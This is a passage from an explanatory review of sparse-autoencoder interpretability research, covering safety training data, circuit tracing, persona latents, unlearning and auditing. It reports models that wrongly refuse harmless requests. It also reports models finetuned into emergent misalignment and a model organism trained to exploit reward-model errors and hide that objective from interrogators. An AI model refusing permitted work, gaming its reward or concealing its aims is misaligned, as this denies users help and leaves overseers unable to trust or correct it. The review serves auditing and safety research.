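The resulting examples activated 99.74% of the target latents, far more than randomly generated safety examples did. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the team had discarded the examples that missed their target. What matters is how the trained model behaves:

| Safety examples in training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
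|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 40,000 existing | 16.5% | 43.0% | 70.25% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |
| 200,000 existing | 24.0% | 19.0% | 78.50% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 new at random | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 new from latents | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |

With 8,000 examples in total, the latent method raised accuracy by 6 points, from 71.75% to 77.75%. Deng and colleagues describe this as better safety. The figures in the table fit

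accuracy = 100% − (harmful requests answered + harmless requests refused) / 2

so we can split the gain. Wrongful refusals fell by 14 points, which adds 7 points to accuracy. Harmful answers rose by 2 points, which takes away 1. The model became more useful, and no better at refusing harmful requests.

Every rate is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests 200 test requests of each kind. If so, the model answered 48 harmful requests instead of 44, a difference that could easily be chance. Wrongful refusals fell from 69 to 41, which is unlikely to be chance alone. The drop is a benefit, since a model that refuses a third of harmless requests is frustrating to use. But these results give a developer who mainly wants to prevent harmful answers no reason to prefer the latent method.

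Alibaba Cloud says the method makes training data about 15 times as efficient. The figure matches the ratio of 120,000 examples to 8,000, two amounts that gave similar accuracy. But 40,000 existing examples did worse than 8,000, so accuracy doesn't rise steadily with the amount of data, which makes a precise ratio hard to justify.

Unlike the toxicity test, this test has a good matched baseline, the random new examples. The comparison shows that the benefit comes from choosing the examples, and a repeat with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the generator gave similar results. But an SAE may not be necessary for making that choice, since Deng and colleagues could also have grouped requests by text similarity and written new ones for the sparsest groups.

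### Teaching a model not to repeat itself

Models sometimes repeat the same passage endlessly. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question and learns from their rewards, but these answers seldom include endless repetition. Deng and colleagues found latents whose activations rise sharply during such loops. For each question, they steered one answer towards repetition so that the model could learn to avoid it.

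On about 10,000 test prompts, repetition fell much faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning in Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The result for Qwen3-30B-A3B is evidence that residual-stream latents can also steer an MoE model. Compared with the models before reinforcement learning, scores rose by 2.3 to 5.8 points on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, but fell by 0.7 to 2.1 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

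The team did not penalise the latents directly, as it had with language switches, because these latents also fire during harmless repetition, such as when a user asks the model to repeat a question. It had first tried to steer the model towards better answers, but steering wasn't enough to produce correct reasoning and could make the text less fluent. Bad examples don't need to be fluent, but that also means a much simpler method might produce them, such as copying a paragraph of the model's own answer until the text reaches its maximum length. Deng and colleagues compare their method only with ordinary reinforcement learning.

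### Independent use and later suites

Other tools made the suite easier to use soon after its release. SAELens can load the wide dictionaries for Qwen3-30B-A3B, as Decode Research's *qwen3-30b-a3b-base* page shows. Visitors to Neuronpedia's *qwen3.5-9b* page can search for latents with their own text. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-27B* page shows latents too, but the site doesn't run that model. People with enough computing power can run Qwen's demo app on their own machines.

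Apart from the study of confabulation and refusal, little published research has used Qwen-Scope so far. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (June 2026) used Adam Karvonen's SAEs for Qwen3-8B, 14B and 32B. Qwen-Scope has no SAEs for the two larger models. The paper also used SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, which suggests that researchers choose SAEs model by model rather than working within one suite.

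Another group at Alibaba addressed the shortage of SAEs for chat models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a suite trained on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B. The suite covers the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs for the two smaller models, but only the residual stream at some layers for the 8B model. The group also steered the models towards refusal with selected latents. Researchers who study refusals in these chat models can use this suite without first checking whether SAEs trained on the base models still work on them.

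Some later releases have a much narrower purpose. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model, but its developer trained it only on code, with 110 million tokens per SAE. The developer wanted to select latents for training a draft model, a small model that proposes text for the large one to check. The download page also offers versions saved after 50 million tokens, because these do better on the model's "thinking" text. Further training on code evidently made the SAEs worse on that text, so a user with a different purpose has reason to test both versions.

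Delisle and Tan also published SAEs from experiments on ten models in the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. So most of the new SAEs are for Qwen or older models. Gemma 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek's models seem to have no comparable suite yet, although small releases on download sites are easy to miss.

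## Closed-model findings repeated on open models

Some of the best-known SAE and transcoder results are from models that outsiders can't download. In 2025 Anthropic traced intermediate steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, and OpenAI found latents in GPT-4o that made it write like a villain. Anthropic also had teams search a specially trained model for a hidden objective. Other researchers, some of them working with Anthropic, have since repeated parts of all three studies on open-weight models.

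Repeating a closed-model finding on an open model replicates the method and tests whether the finding generalizes, but it cannot verify the original claim about the closed model. For example, even if Gemma 2 2B computes "Texas" as an intermediate step when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude may not, and the reverse is also possible. Checking the claim about Claude requires Claude's weights and Anthropic's dictionary. However, a fault in the method found on an open model is a reason to doubt closed-model results obtained the same way.

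### How Anthropic builds an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph, which shows the latents behind one prediction and the links between them, in four steps:

1. **Replace the MLP blocks.** A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes over from the MLP blocks. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents. Its output is never quite right, so the researchers add back the difference at each layer and token as an "error node". The model's output on this prompt is then exactly the original one.
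2. **Freeze attention.** They record how much each attention head drew from each token, along with the scaling factors in the normalisation steps, and hold these values fixed. Each latent's pre-activation is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
3. **Trace linear effects.** As with single-layer transcoders, an earlier latent contributes its activation times a weight. Here the weight adds up all the direct paths to the later latent, including those through attention.
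4. **Prune.** About a hundred latents are active on each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Keeping only the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour.

As a toy example, take a latent that promotes the word "Austin", with a threshold of 2.5 and these inputs:

| Source | Activation × weight | Contribution |
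|---|---|---|
| "Texas" latent | 4 × 0.75 | 3.0 |
| "Capital city" latent | 2 × 0.5 | 1.0 |
| The token "Dallas" directly | 1 × 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Error nodes | 1 × 0.4 | 0.4 |

The pre-activation is 5, so the latent fires. Without the "Texas" latent, the pre-activation would be 2 and this latent would stay off. The 0.4 from the error nodes can't be traced further back, because error nodes have no inputs.

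Because attention is frozen, the graph also can't explain why the model moved information about Texas from one token to another, only that it did. The replacement gives the right output on the prompt but may use a different mechanism from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the graph by changing latents in the original model. Later latents and the output mostly responded as the graph predicted.

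### An open library and its transcoders

On 29 May 2025 Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public implementation, which participants in the company's Fellows program had built with Decode Research. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the library and the dictionaries available for it:

| Model | Single-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
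|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU, from Gemma Scope | Two ReLU sets of different widths |
| Llama 3.2 1B | ReLU | One ReLU set |
| Qwen3, dense models from 0.6B to 14B | ReLU | None |

Hanna and colleagues trained all of these except the Gemma Scope set. According to Neuronpedia, the library has since added support for TopK transcoders trained at Meta.

A set of transcoders is often much larger than the language model itself, so the library keeps the decoders on disk and loads them only when needed. Tracing Gemma 2 2B takes a graphics card with about 15 gigabytes of memory, and larger models take up to 40. Users without such a card can make graphs for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B on Neuronpedia's website. They had made over 7,000 graphs by the time Lin (2025) announced in *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* that the site could also run interventions.

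### From Dallas to Sacramento

Anthropic had found that its models complete "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" through an intermediate Texas step. Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B with a cross-layer transcoder of 2.5 million latents. They made a graph for the prompt, read the example texts for its latents and grouped those that seemed to stand for Texas. A second graph, for the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas, gave them a group of California latents.

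The graph suggests that the Texas latents determine which capital the model names. To test this, they reran the Dallas prompt and, at the token "Dallas", multiplied the activations of the Texas latents by −4 and set the California latents to 10 times their original values. They applied these changes in layers 16 to 21, late enough in the model for all the altered latents to have an effect.

| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
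|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | Below 0.036 | 0.303 |
| San | Below 0.036 | 0.112 |

The rise of Sacramento is the most informative result. Almost any large disturbance could make Austin less likely, but general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. "San" also fits, since several Californian city names begin with it.

Still, this result comes from one prompt, and the changes are extreme. Multiplying the Texas latents by −4 goes well beyond switching them off, although the figure's caption calls it ablation. Making both changes at once also hides how much each contributed. Setting the Texas latents to zero and leaving the California latents unchanged would show whether the model needs the Texas latents to answer "Austin".

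Anyone with the library can run that test, although the probabilities are for a differently worded prompt, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Anyone running it should first check which files to use. The graph that Hanna and colleagues link to probably comes from a narrower dictionary than the one they name. A CLT with 2.5 million latents would have about 96,000 in each of Gemma's 26 layers, but every latent in that graph is numbered below 16,384.

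A second test reproduced Anthropic's finding that a model can represent a concept separately from the language of its answer. Given the Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays", Gemma normally continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". With the Spanish latents set to −2 times their activation, it wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics".

### What held up in the 2025 review

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint review of circuit tracing. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the open versions reproduced many of the original findings and produced generally sensible graphs, though some pieces were missing or uninterpretable. The open models were much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so their behaviours were often less interesting.

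In Gemma 2 2B, the review confirms the Texas step but also finds paths that lead straight from Dallas to Austin. The model therefore seems to combine two-step reasoning with a remembered association. This might be why Austin kept a probability of 0.087 after the intervention, although nobody has tested that explanation.

Researchers found latents in Llama 3.2 1B that track where clauses end and help the model interpret fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", which could continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded". Changing these latents changed the continuation. The researchers used Anthropic's method to produce a new finding rather than to repeat a closed-model one.

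Goodfire used a CLT to study a GPT-2 behaviour that a 2023 study had already explained without one. GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Goodfire found CLT latents that do part of this job, but many were narrow. One fires only when the first year ends in a number near 11, then promotes larger numbers and suppresses smaller ones. Another promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* takes the results as support for CLTs, but also as a hint that sparse dictionaries may divide up a mechanism differently from how the model does.

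The review gives a sharper example of that problem. Other work suggests that language models place numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition contain "lookup table" latents instead of the helix, each for a particular combination of inputs. Transcoder training rewards keeping the information in an activation vector but not its geometry, so a dictionary can break a smooth curve into unrelated pieces. Anthropic's graphs of Claude rely on the same kind of training, so the concern applies to them too.

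Each graph also describes a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. In many graphs, error nodes take up so much space that researchers cannot follow the important paths.

To measure that last problem, the reviewers use a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. CLTs generally scored higher than single-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with equal numbers of parameters, though the gap wasn't dramatic. Two techniques that Google DeepMind later used in Gemma Scope 2 did less well:

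- Skip connections lowered the reconstruction error on GPT-2 but generally did not raise the replacement score. They helped somewhat on Llama.
- End-to-end finetuning of a GPT-2 skip transcoder cut the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

Improving a dictionary's predictions therefore doesn't necessarily make its circuits easier to trace. The reviewers recommend training with an L0 about 5 to 10 times higher than the final graph needs, then pruning the rest.

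Transcoders may not be necessary for some of these results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one of Anthropic's case studies using the model's own neurons and gets similar results. This fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that many transcoder latents are close copies of neurons.

### Persona latents in GPT-4o

Finetuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. After OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

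In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment using an SAE with 2.1 million latents for GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the original and finetuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out bad behaviour, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose after finetuning. They averaged over nine misaligned models to make the ranking more reliable.

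They then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the 10 that produced the most misaligned answers. For each latent, they used the highest steering strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. Steering the finetuned models in the opposite direction with the same latents reduced their misalignment.

The most effective latent was number 10 in the ranking. It fires on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play an unrestricted persona, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several other latents concern sarcasm. The researchers think that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters during pretraining, and that finetuning on bad advice strengthens the characters because they make that advice more likely, so the model also shows the rest of their behaviour.

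The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning of misalignment, before it showed in the model's answers. The latent's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the finetuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their task was easier than a real audit. They already knew about the bad behaviour, had prompts that reliably produced it, and compared models before and after a short finetuning run. When they ranked latents on the finetuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. But they used the known misbehaviour to confirm that these latents mattered.

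OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 latents whose activations had fallen most. Steering some of them back up also realigned the misaligned models. Bad finetuning thus seems to weaken the model's usual assistant character as well as strengthen a bad one.

### Persona latents in Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen reported similar latents in open models in 2025, after training SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues published a larger test in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They used the same SAEs and added two Gemma models, for which Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 already had suitable SAEs.

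Researchers finetuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice in the same field. Comparing the two copies excludes changes that come only from training on a subject such as medicine. The copies trained on harmful advice gave bad answers to unrelated questions 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for those trained on good advice.

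From the 200 latents in each field that had risen or fallen most, Vetter and colleagues chose 25 to 39 per model by reading their labels. They steered the copies trained on good advice with these latents, under the same 10% limit on incoherent answers:

| Model | Latents chosen | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
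| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 21.3% |

The last column applies the same 10% limit to the results for each field. In their own summary, Vetter and colleagues report 24.6% for Qwen, which matches none of those results.

The latent behind the 62% is number 16410 in the Gemma 3 SAE. It fires on attempts to switch a chatbot into an "evil" mode, and steering with it makes the model call itself a harmful assistant and describe cruel plans. Its label and behaviour closely resemble those of OpenAI's toxic persona latent, but the two models have different activation spaces, so the latents' directions aren't directly comparable. The percentages aren't comparable with OpenAI's either, because OpenAI used a stricter grader and different questions.

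The steering figures are also somewhat inflated, since each is the best result over many latents and strengths, measured on the same eight questions. As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered each model with 50 random latents from the same pool of strongly shifted latents. The best rate for a random latent averaged 0.06% in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, while the chosen latents averaged 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28%. Reading the labels therefore helped to find effective latents, although four fifths of the chosen ones did not cause misalignment. The main results omit a random average for Gemma 3, which had the largest effect.

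Three of the four effective Llama latents and one of the five effective Qwen latents were already on Arditi and Chen's list. This overlap is meaningful because the two groups selected latents differently. However, they used the same SAEs, so the overlap provides little evidence about whether a newly trained SAE would contain these latents.

OpenAI's finding about assistant latents also held in Llama and Qwen. Strengthening a Llama latent for statements about the assistant's role cut misalignment after medical finetuning from 22.9% to 1.7%. A safety-warning latent in Qwen lowered it from 20.7% to 2.5%. Misalignment was harder to reduce in models finetuned on security advice. The latents that caused the most misalignment were not always the best at removing it.

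The broad pattern, in which a few persona latents can cause or suppress misalignment, also holds outside GPT-4o. The early-warning result is less certain because Vetter and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with small amounts of bad data. Repeating it would require only more finetuning runs, since they already had the SAEs.

The team asked what kind of text the latents come from. The models' pretraining data is private, so they searched a million web documents from an open corpus. The documents that most strongly activated the effective latents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

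Finetuning on those human-written documents, lightly edited into answers, did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, with 32% of answers incoherent. Finetuning on new question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents brought Gemma 3 to 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs based on random documents gave 4.0%, so the subject matter contributed as well as the format. It remains unclear whether the human text failed because it didn't read like a chatbot's answer or because a language model hadn't written it.

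### Anthropic's auditing exercise

The persona studies started from visible behaviour. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a harder test, in which researchers had to find out what was wrong with a model that seemed to behave well.

The company trained a model to exploit errors in a reward model, the automatic grader that scores answers during training. It first taught the model about a list of such errors, such as a supposed preference for answers that recommend films, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited listed errors it hadn't been trained to exploit, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing the grader. Further training taught it to hide this aim.

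Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three identified it, using SAEs, searches of the training data and attacks on the model's behaviour. The fourth could only query the model through an API, and failed. This shows that deeper access helps, but not how much SAEs contributed, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* reports that one successful method did not need an SAE. A language model can write the user's side of a conversation as well as the assistant's, and the simulated user sometimes revealed information that the assistant would not reveal.

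### The open version on Llama 3.3 70B

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released its weights and training data. They first trained Llama on Anthropic's synthetic documents, which describe 52 reward-model errors. Anthropic had used reinforcement learning for the next stage. Because that needs complex software, the researchers instead used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. For each prompt, they paired the two answers that exploited the most errors with the two that exploited the fewest.

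A final round of DPO trained the model not to admit that it exploited the errors. Before that round, an automated interrogator often got the model to confess. Afterwards the model almost never confessed, even when the interrogator knew about the behavior. It kept exploiting the errors, including five that the DPO data had left out.

The persona methods revealed the objective at rates close to zero in the open version. In Anthropic's version, having the model write the user's side revealed it in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a third-person description of the assistant did so in 11.4%. With only 100 samples per method, a true rate of 1.2% would still give zero successes about 30% of the time, so the first method's true rate may not have changed. The fall from 11.4% is far too large to be chance. The difference may come from the base model or the training method, since both changed.

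Sheshadri and colleagues then tried Goodfire's published SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. They summed each latent's activation on the token that opens the assistant's turn, across all the prompts in the DPO data, and examined the top 20 of the 65,536 latents. One of these, latent 30277, fired where the model quoted a country's population for no reason, used needless decimals, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. It also fired on the documents that describe these errors.

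One latent therefore linked seemingly unrelated behaviours after interrogation had failed. The SAE had not been trained on this model's training documents, whereas Anthropic's team had trained its SAE on those of its own model. The report gives the latent's number, so anyone with Goodfire's weights can check it, which isn't possible for the deception latents that Berg and colleagues steered.

But Sheshadri and colleagues knew the list of errors before they looked. In the original Llama, latent 30277 fires mainly on chemistry and technology, with some texts about machine learning. An auditor who didn't know the errors might have dismissed it as a science latent. The researchers ran no auditing game and say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team find the objective.

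A small outside study of the released model, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, also found latents related to hiding the objective. The difference between concealment and confession appeared in separate releases of the data when the analysis covered only the assistant's answers, but disappeared when the analysis averaged over whole conversations. Some of the latents reflected patterns that were already present in the base model and that training had strengthened.

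Outsiders can now run the blind test that the open version lacked. Anthropic has released AuditBench, a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to disclose it. A parallel set uses Qwen3-32B. The release includes an automated investigator, so researchers can give it different tools and count how often it finds the right answer. Anthropic warns that such an agent may underuse a tool, fail to separate signal from noise, or collect good evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion, which would be easy to do with a latent like 30277.

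## What outside researchers found when they used and tested the suites

Within four months of Gemma Scope's release, two projects had used it to study hallucination and to suppress dangerous knowledge. Both came out of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and had members of the Gemma Scope team as coauthors, so they were not entirely independent of DeepMind. Later studies compared SAEs with simpler methods and with SAEs that had random parts, and their results were much less favourable.

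### Latents for names a model knows

A chatbot asked about a nonexistent basketball player may say it has no information about him, or it may make up a birthplace. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched Gemma Scope for latents that distinguish names the model can recall facts about from names it can't.

They took players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B on facts about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest, ran the SAEs on the last token of each name, and calculated for each latent

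separation = share of unknown names where it fires − share of known names where it fires

and the reverse for latents that mark known names. To find latents that work for every kind of name, they ranked each one by its lowest score across the four kinds. Suppose one latent scores 0.9 on players, films and cities but 0.1 on songs, and another scores 0.6 on all four. The second ranks higher. They also excluded latents that fire on more than 2% of random tokens.

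The latents that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. In the 2B model, the top latent for unknown names fires on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Latents for unknown names also fired more often, and those for known names less often, on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the instruction-tuned models on 100 questions about unknown names. In the 2B model, adding the unknown-name direction raised refusals to almost 100% for all four kinds of name. Adding the known-name direction lowered refusals slightly, and the model invented facts about Wilson Brown. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual-stream vector, so the researchers also steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength for comparison.

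Another of their experiments doesn't depend on steering strength. They edited every matrix W that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer write along the unknown-name direction d, which has length 1:

W_new = W − (W d) dᵀ

Refusals fell sharply, which is better evidence that the chat model normally uses this direction when it declines to answer. Because the SAEs were trained on the base model, the result also suggests that chat training repurposed a signal the base model already had.

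The mechanism partly involves some late attention heads, which copy facts from a name to the end of the question and attend less to unknown names. Steering with the unknown-name latent made these heads attend less to known names too. It also made the model less likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew someone.

Ferrando and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 3.1 8B using Llama Scope, although the effects in that model and in Gemma 2 9B were weaker than in Gemma 2 2B. The Llama result is valuable because Llama Scope's SAEs were trained on a different language model, with different text and a different method, than Gemma Scope's.

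They also found a latent that helps predict wrong answers, with an AUROC of 73.2%. This means the latent correctly ranks a random pair of one right and one wrong answer about 73% of the time. It comes from a separately published SAE for the first-generation Gemma 2B chat model.

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A circuit for saying "I don't know" is active by default, and latents for known names switch it off. Hallucinations may often happen when these latents switch it off by mistake. In the earlier study of the open Gemma models, the unknown-name latent had the stronger effect, but both studies link hallucination to a model's recognition of names.

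### Suppressing knowledge of biology

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge from models that could help someone build biological weapons. They used a public benchmark of 1,273 multiple-choice questions, but kept only those that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, which removed nearly all lucky guesses. The first-generation Gemma 2B chat model answered 172 questions correctly under every ordering.

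Whenever a chosen latent fired, the researchers set its activation to a fixed negative value. They first tried this with an SAE they had trained themselves, using a latent that fires on text about natural selection and adaptation. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the model still gave the correct answer, A, a probability above 99% when the latent was set to zero. When it was set to about −20, the model gave C a probability above 99% instead. The latent's highest activation on the benchmark was 10.9, so the negative value needed was about twice as large in magnitude.

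Whether this is forgetting is debatable. A model that had lost the fact and was guessing would be right on about 6 of the 24 orderings. This model was right on 5, but on the original ordering it chose one wrong answer with certainty.

For a larger test on Gemma 2 2B, Farrell and colleagues used a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3. They excluded latents that fired often on Wikipedia, then selected the 10, 20 or 50 that fired most on texts about bioweapons. They compared editing these latents with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a finetuning method that disrupts the model's activations on dangerous text while preserving them on other text.

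The SAE edits could lower the benchmark score about as far as RMU did, but they did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography. However, they raised the prediction loss on ordinary web text less than RMU did, which may be because the edits change nothing where the chosen latents don't fire.

To test whether the decoder directions mattered, the team also tried using the encoder to detect when a biology latent fired, but then pushing along a random latent's direction. This worked much worse than the real direction in Gemma 2 2B, but just as well in the first-generation model. The intervention on that older model may simply have disrupted it whenever the SAE detected a biology question.

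The knowledge also stays in the weights, so anyone who has downloaded the model can run it without the edit. The method makes more sense for a model behind an API. Work on the idea has continued with *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), which defends this kind of edit, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (September 2026).

### Latents compared with ordinary classifiers

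In 2025, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues published SAEBench, a shared set of tests that measure more than reconstruction. One test, sparse probing, finds the latent that best separates texts with and without a concept, then measures how well a classifier can detect the concept from that latent alone. Others measure feature absorption or check whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant clue.

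A causal editing test uses facts about cities. It replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

SAEBench helps users choose between SAEs, but they also need to know whether an SAE beats a simpler method. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* for probes, which are classifiers trained on activations. An SAE computes its latents from the activation vector, so they can't contain information that the vector lacks, but they could still make a concept easier for the classifier to learn. If one latent already represents the concept, a few labelled examples might be enough to find it.

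*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tests classifiers trained on SAE latents in four conditions where the latents should help most: few labelled examples, few examples of one class, wrong labels, and test texts that differ from the training texts. These classifiers did not consistently beat the baselines. SAEs also seemed good at finding spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple methods without an SAE achieved similar results.

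The researchers had hoped for a different outcome. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how they were repeatedly misled by promising early results that disappeared once they found a stronger baseline. It also warns that reconstruction loss, which newer SAE designs have improved, may be a poor guide to usefulness.

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported DeepMind's negative results on detecting harmful intent with sparse autoencoders. They too tested whether classifiers still worked on prompts unlike those they were trained on, and they described linear probes as very effective and needing little compute. The two studies share some researchers, so their findings are not fully independent.

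Better SAE training may narrow the gap. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, suspected that poor generalisation and absorption in SAEs share a cause, which is reliance on words that usually occur together. They replaced 30% of the language model's input tokens with "…" during SAE training to break up such patterns.

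At an L0 of 20, masking raised the absorption score for Gemma 2 2B from 90.8 to 94.6 (higher means less absorption). At an L0 of 80 or 160, the score fell slightly. On eight datasets with unfamiliar test texts, masking improved the average result by 1.5% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma, but probes on the raw activations still did better. Masking is therefore a modest improvement for very sparse SAEs, and a linear probe is still the better first choice for detecting a known concept.

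### Steering compared with prompting

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compares ways to steer Gemma 2 2B and 9B and to detect concepts in their activations. Asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt steered the models best, followed by finetuning, and both outperformed sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAE latents were also worse at detecting concepts than a simple baseline, the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept.

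The AxBench result depends partly on how researchers choose the latents. A label usually describes the texts that activate a latent, which depend on the encoder, but steering uses the latent's decoder direction. In a reply later that year, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued that latents with a clear input pattern often have no clear effect on the output. When they removed latents with weak output effects, steering became two to three times as effective and was competitive with supervised methods. AxBench therefore shows that labels are a poor way to choose latents for steering, but not how well the best latents can steer.

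Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied the two sides of a latent using only the weights. They calculated two scores for every token in the vocabulary:

input score = encoder direction · the token's embedding

output score = normalised decoder direction · the token's output weights

A high input score means the token tends to activate the latent, while a high output score means the latent makes the token more likely. A latent counted as "semantic" if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens and its top tokens had similar spellings and embeddings.

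About 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in the 9B model passed by output scores. These percentages depend on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set the cutoff for each of the three criteria at its median in a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so at most half the latents in that layer could pass. The differences between layers are more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the early layers passed by output scores, but over 50% did in the last layer. The pass rate by input scores was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model.

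An ablation test supports the output scores. Liu and Deng set semantic latents to zero and measured how much the top token's score changed. They then did the same with non-semantic latents of matched size at the same positions. Removing the semantic latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer.

This explains how an early Llama latent can have a good label and still be useless for steering the model's output. But a latent that fails the token test may instead have an effect through attention. The unknown-name latent partly works that way, so choosing latents only by the words they promote could miss others like it.

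### Are latents the model's real units?

If an SAE found the units in which a model represents concepts, other SAEs trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose had already shown that many latents do not recur when only the random seed changes. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different widths and concluded that SAEs do not find canonical units of analysis.

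In "Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis", researchers inserted latents from a wide SAE into a narrow one. Some latents improved the reconstruction, which showed that the narrow SAE had missed something, while others mostly duplicated what it already had. The researchers also trained an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE and found that it could break latents into smaller parts. For example, a latent for Einstein split into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. Narrow SAEs are therefore incomplete, and latents in wide ones can still be divided, so making an SAE wider won't settle which units are right.

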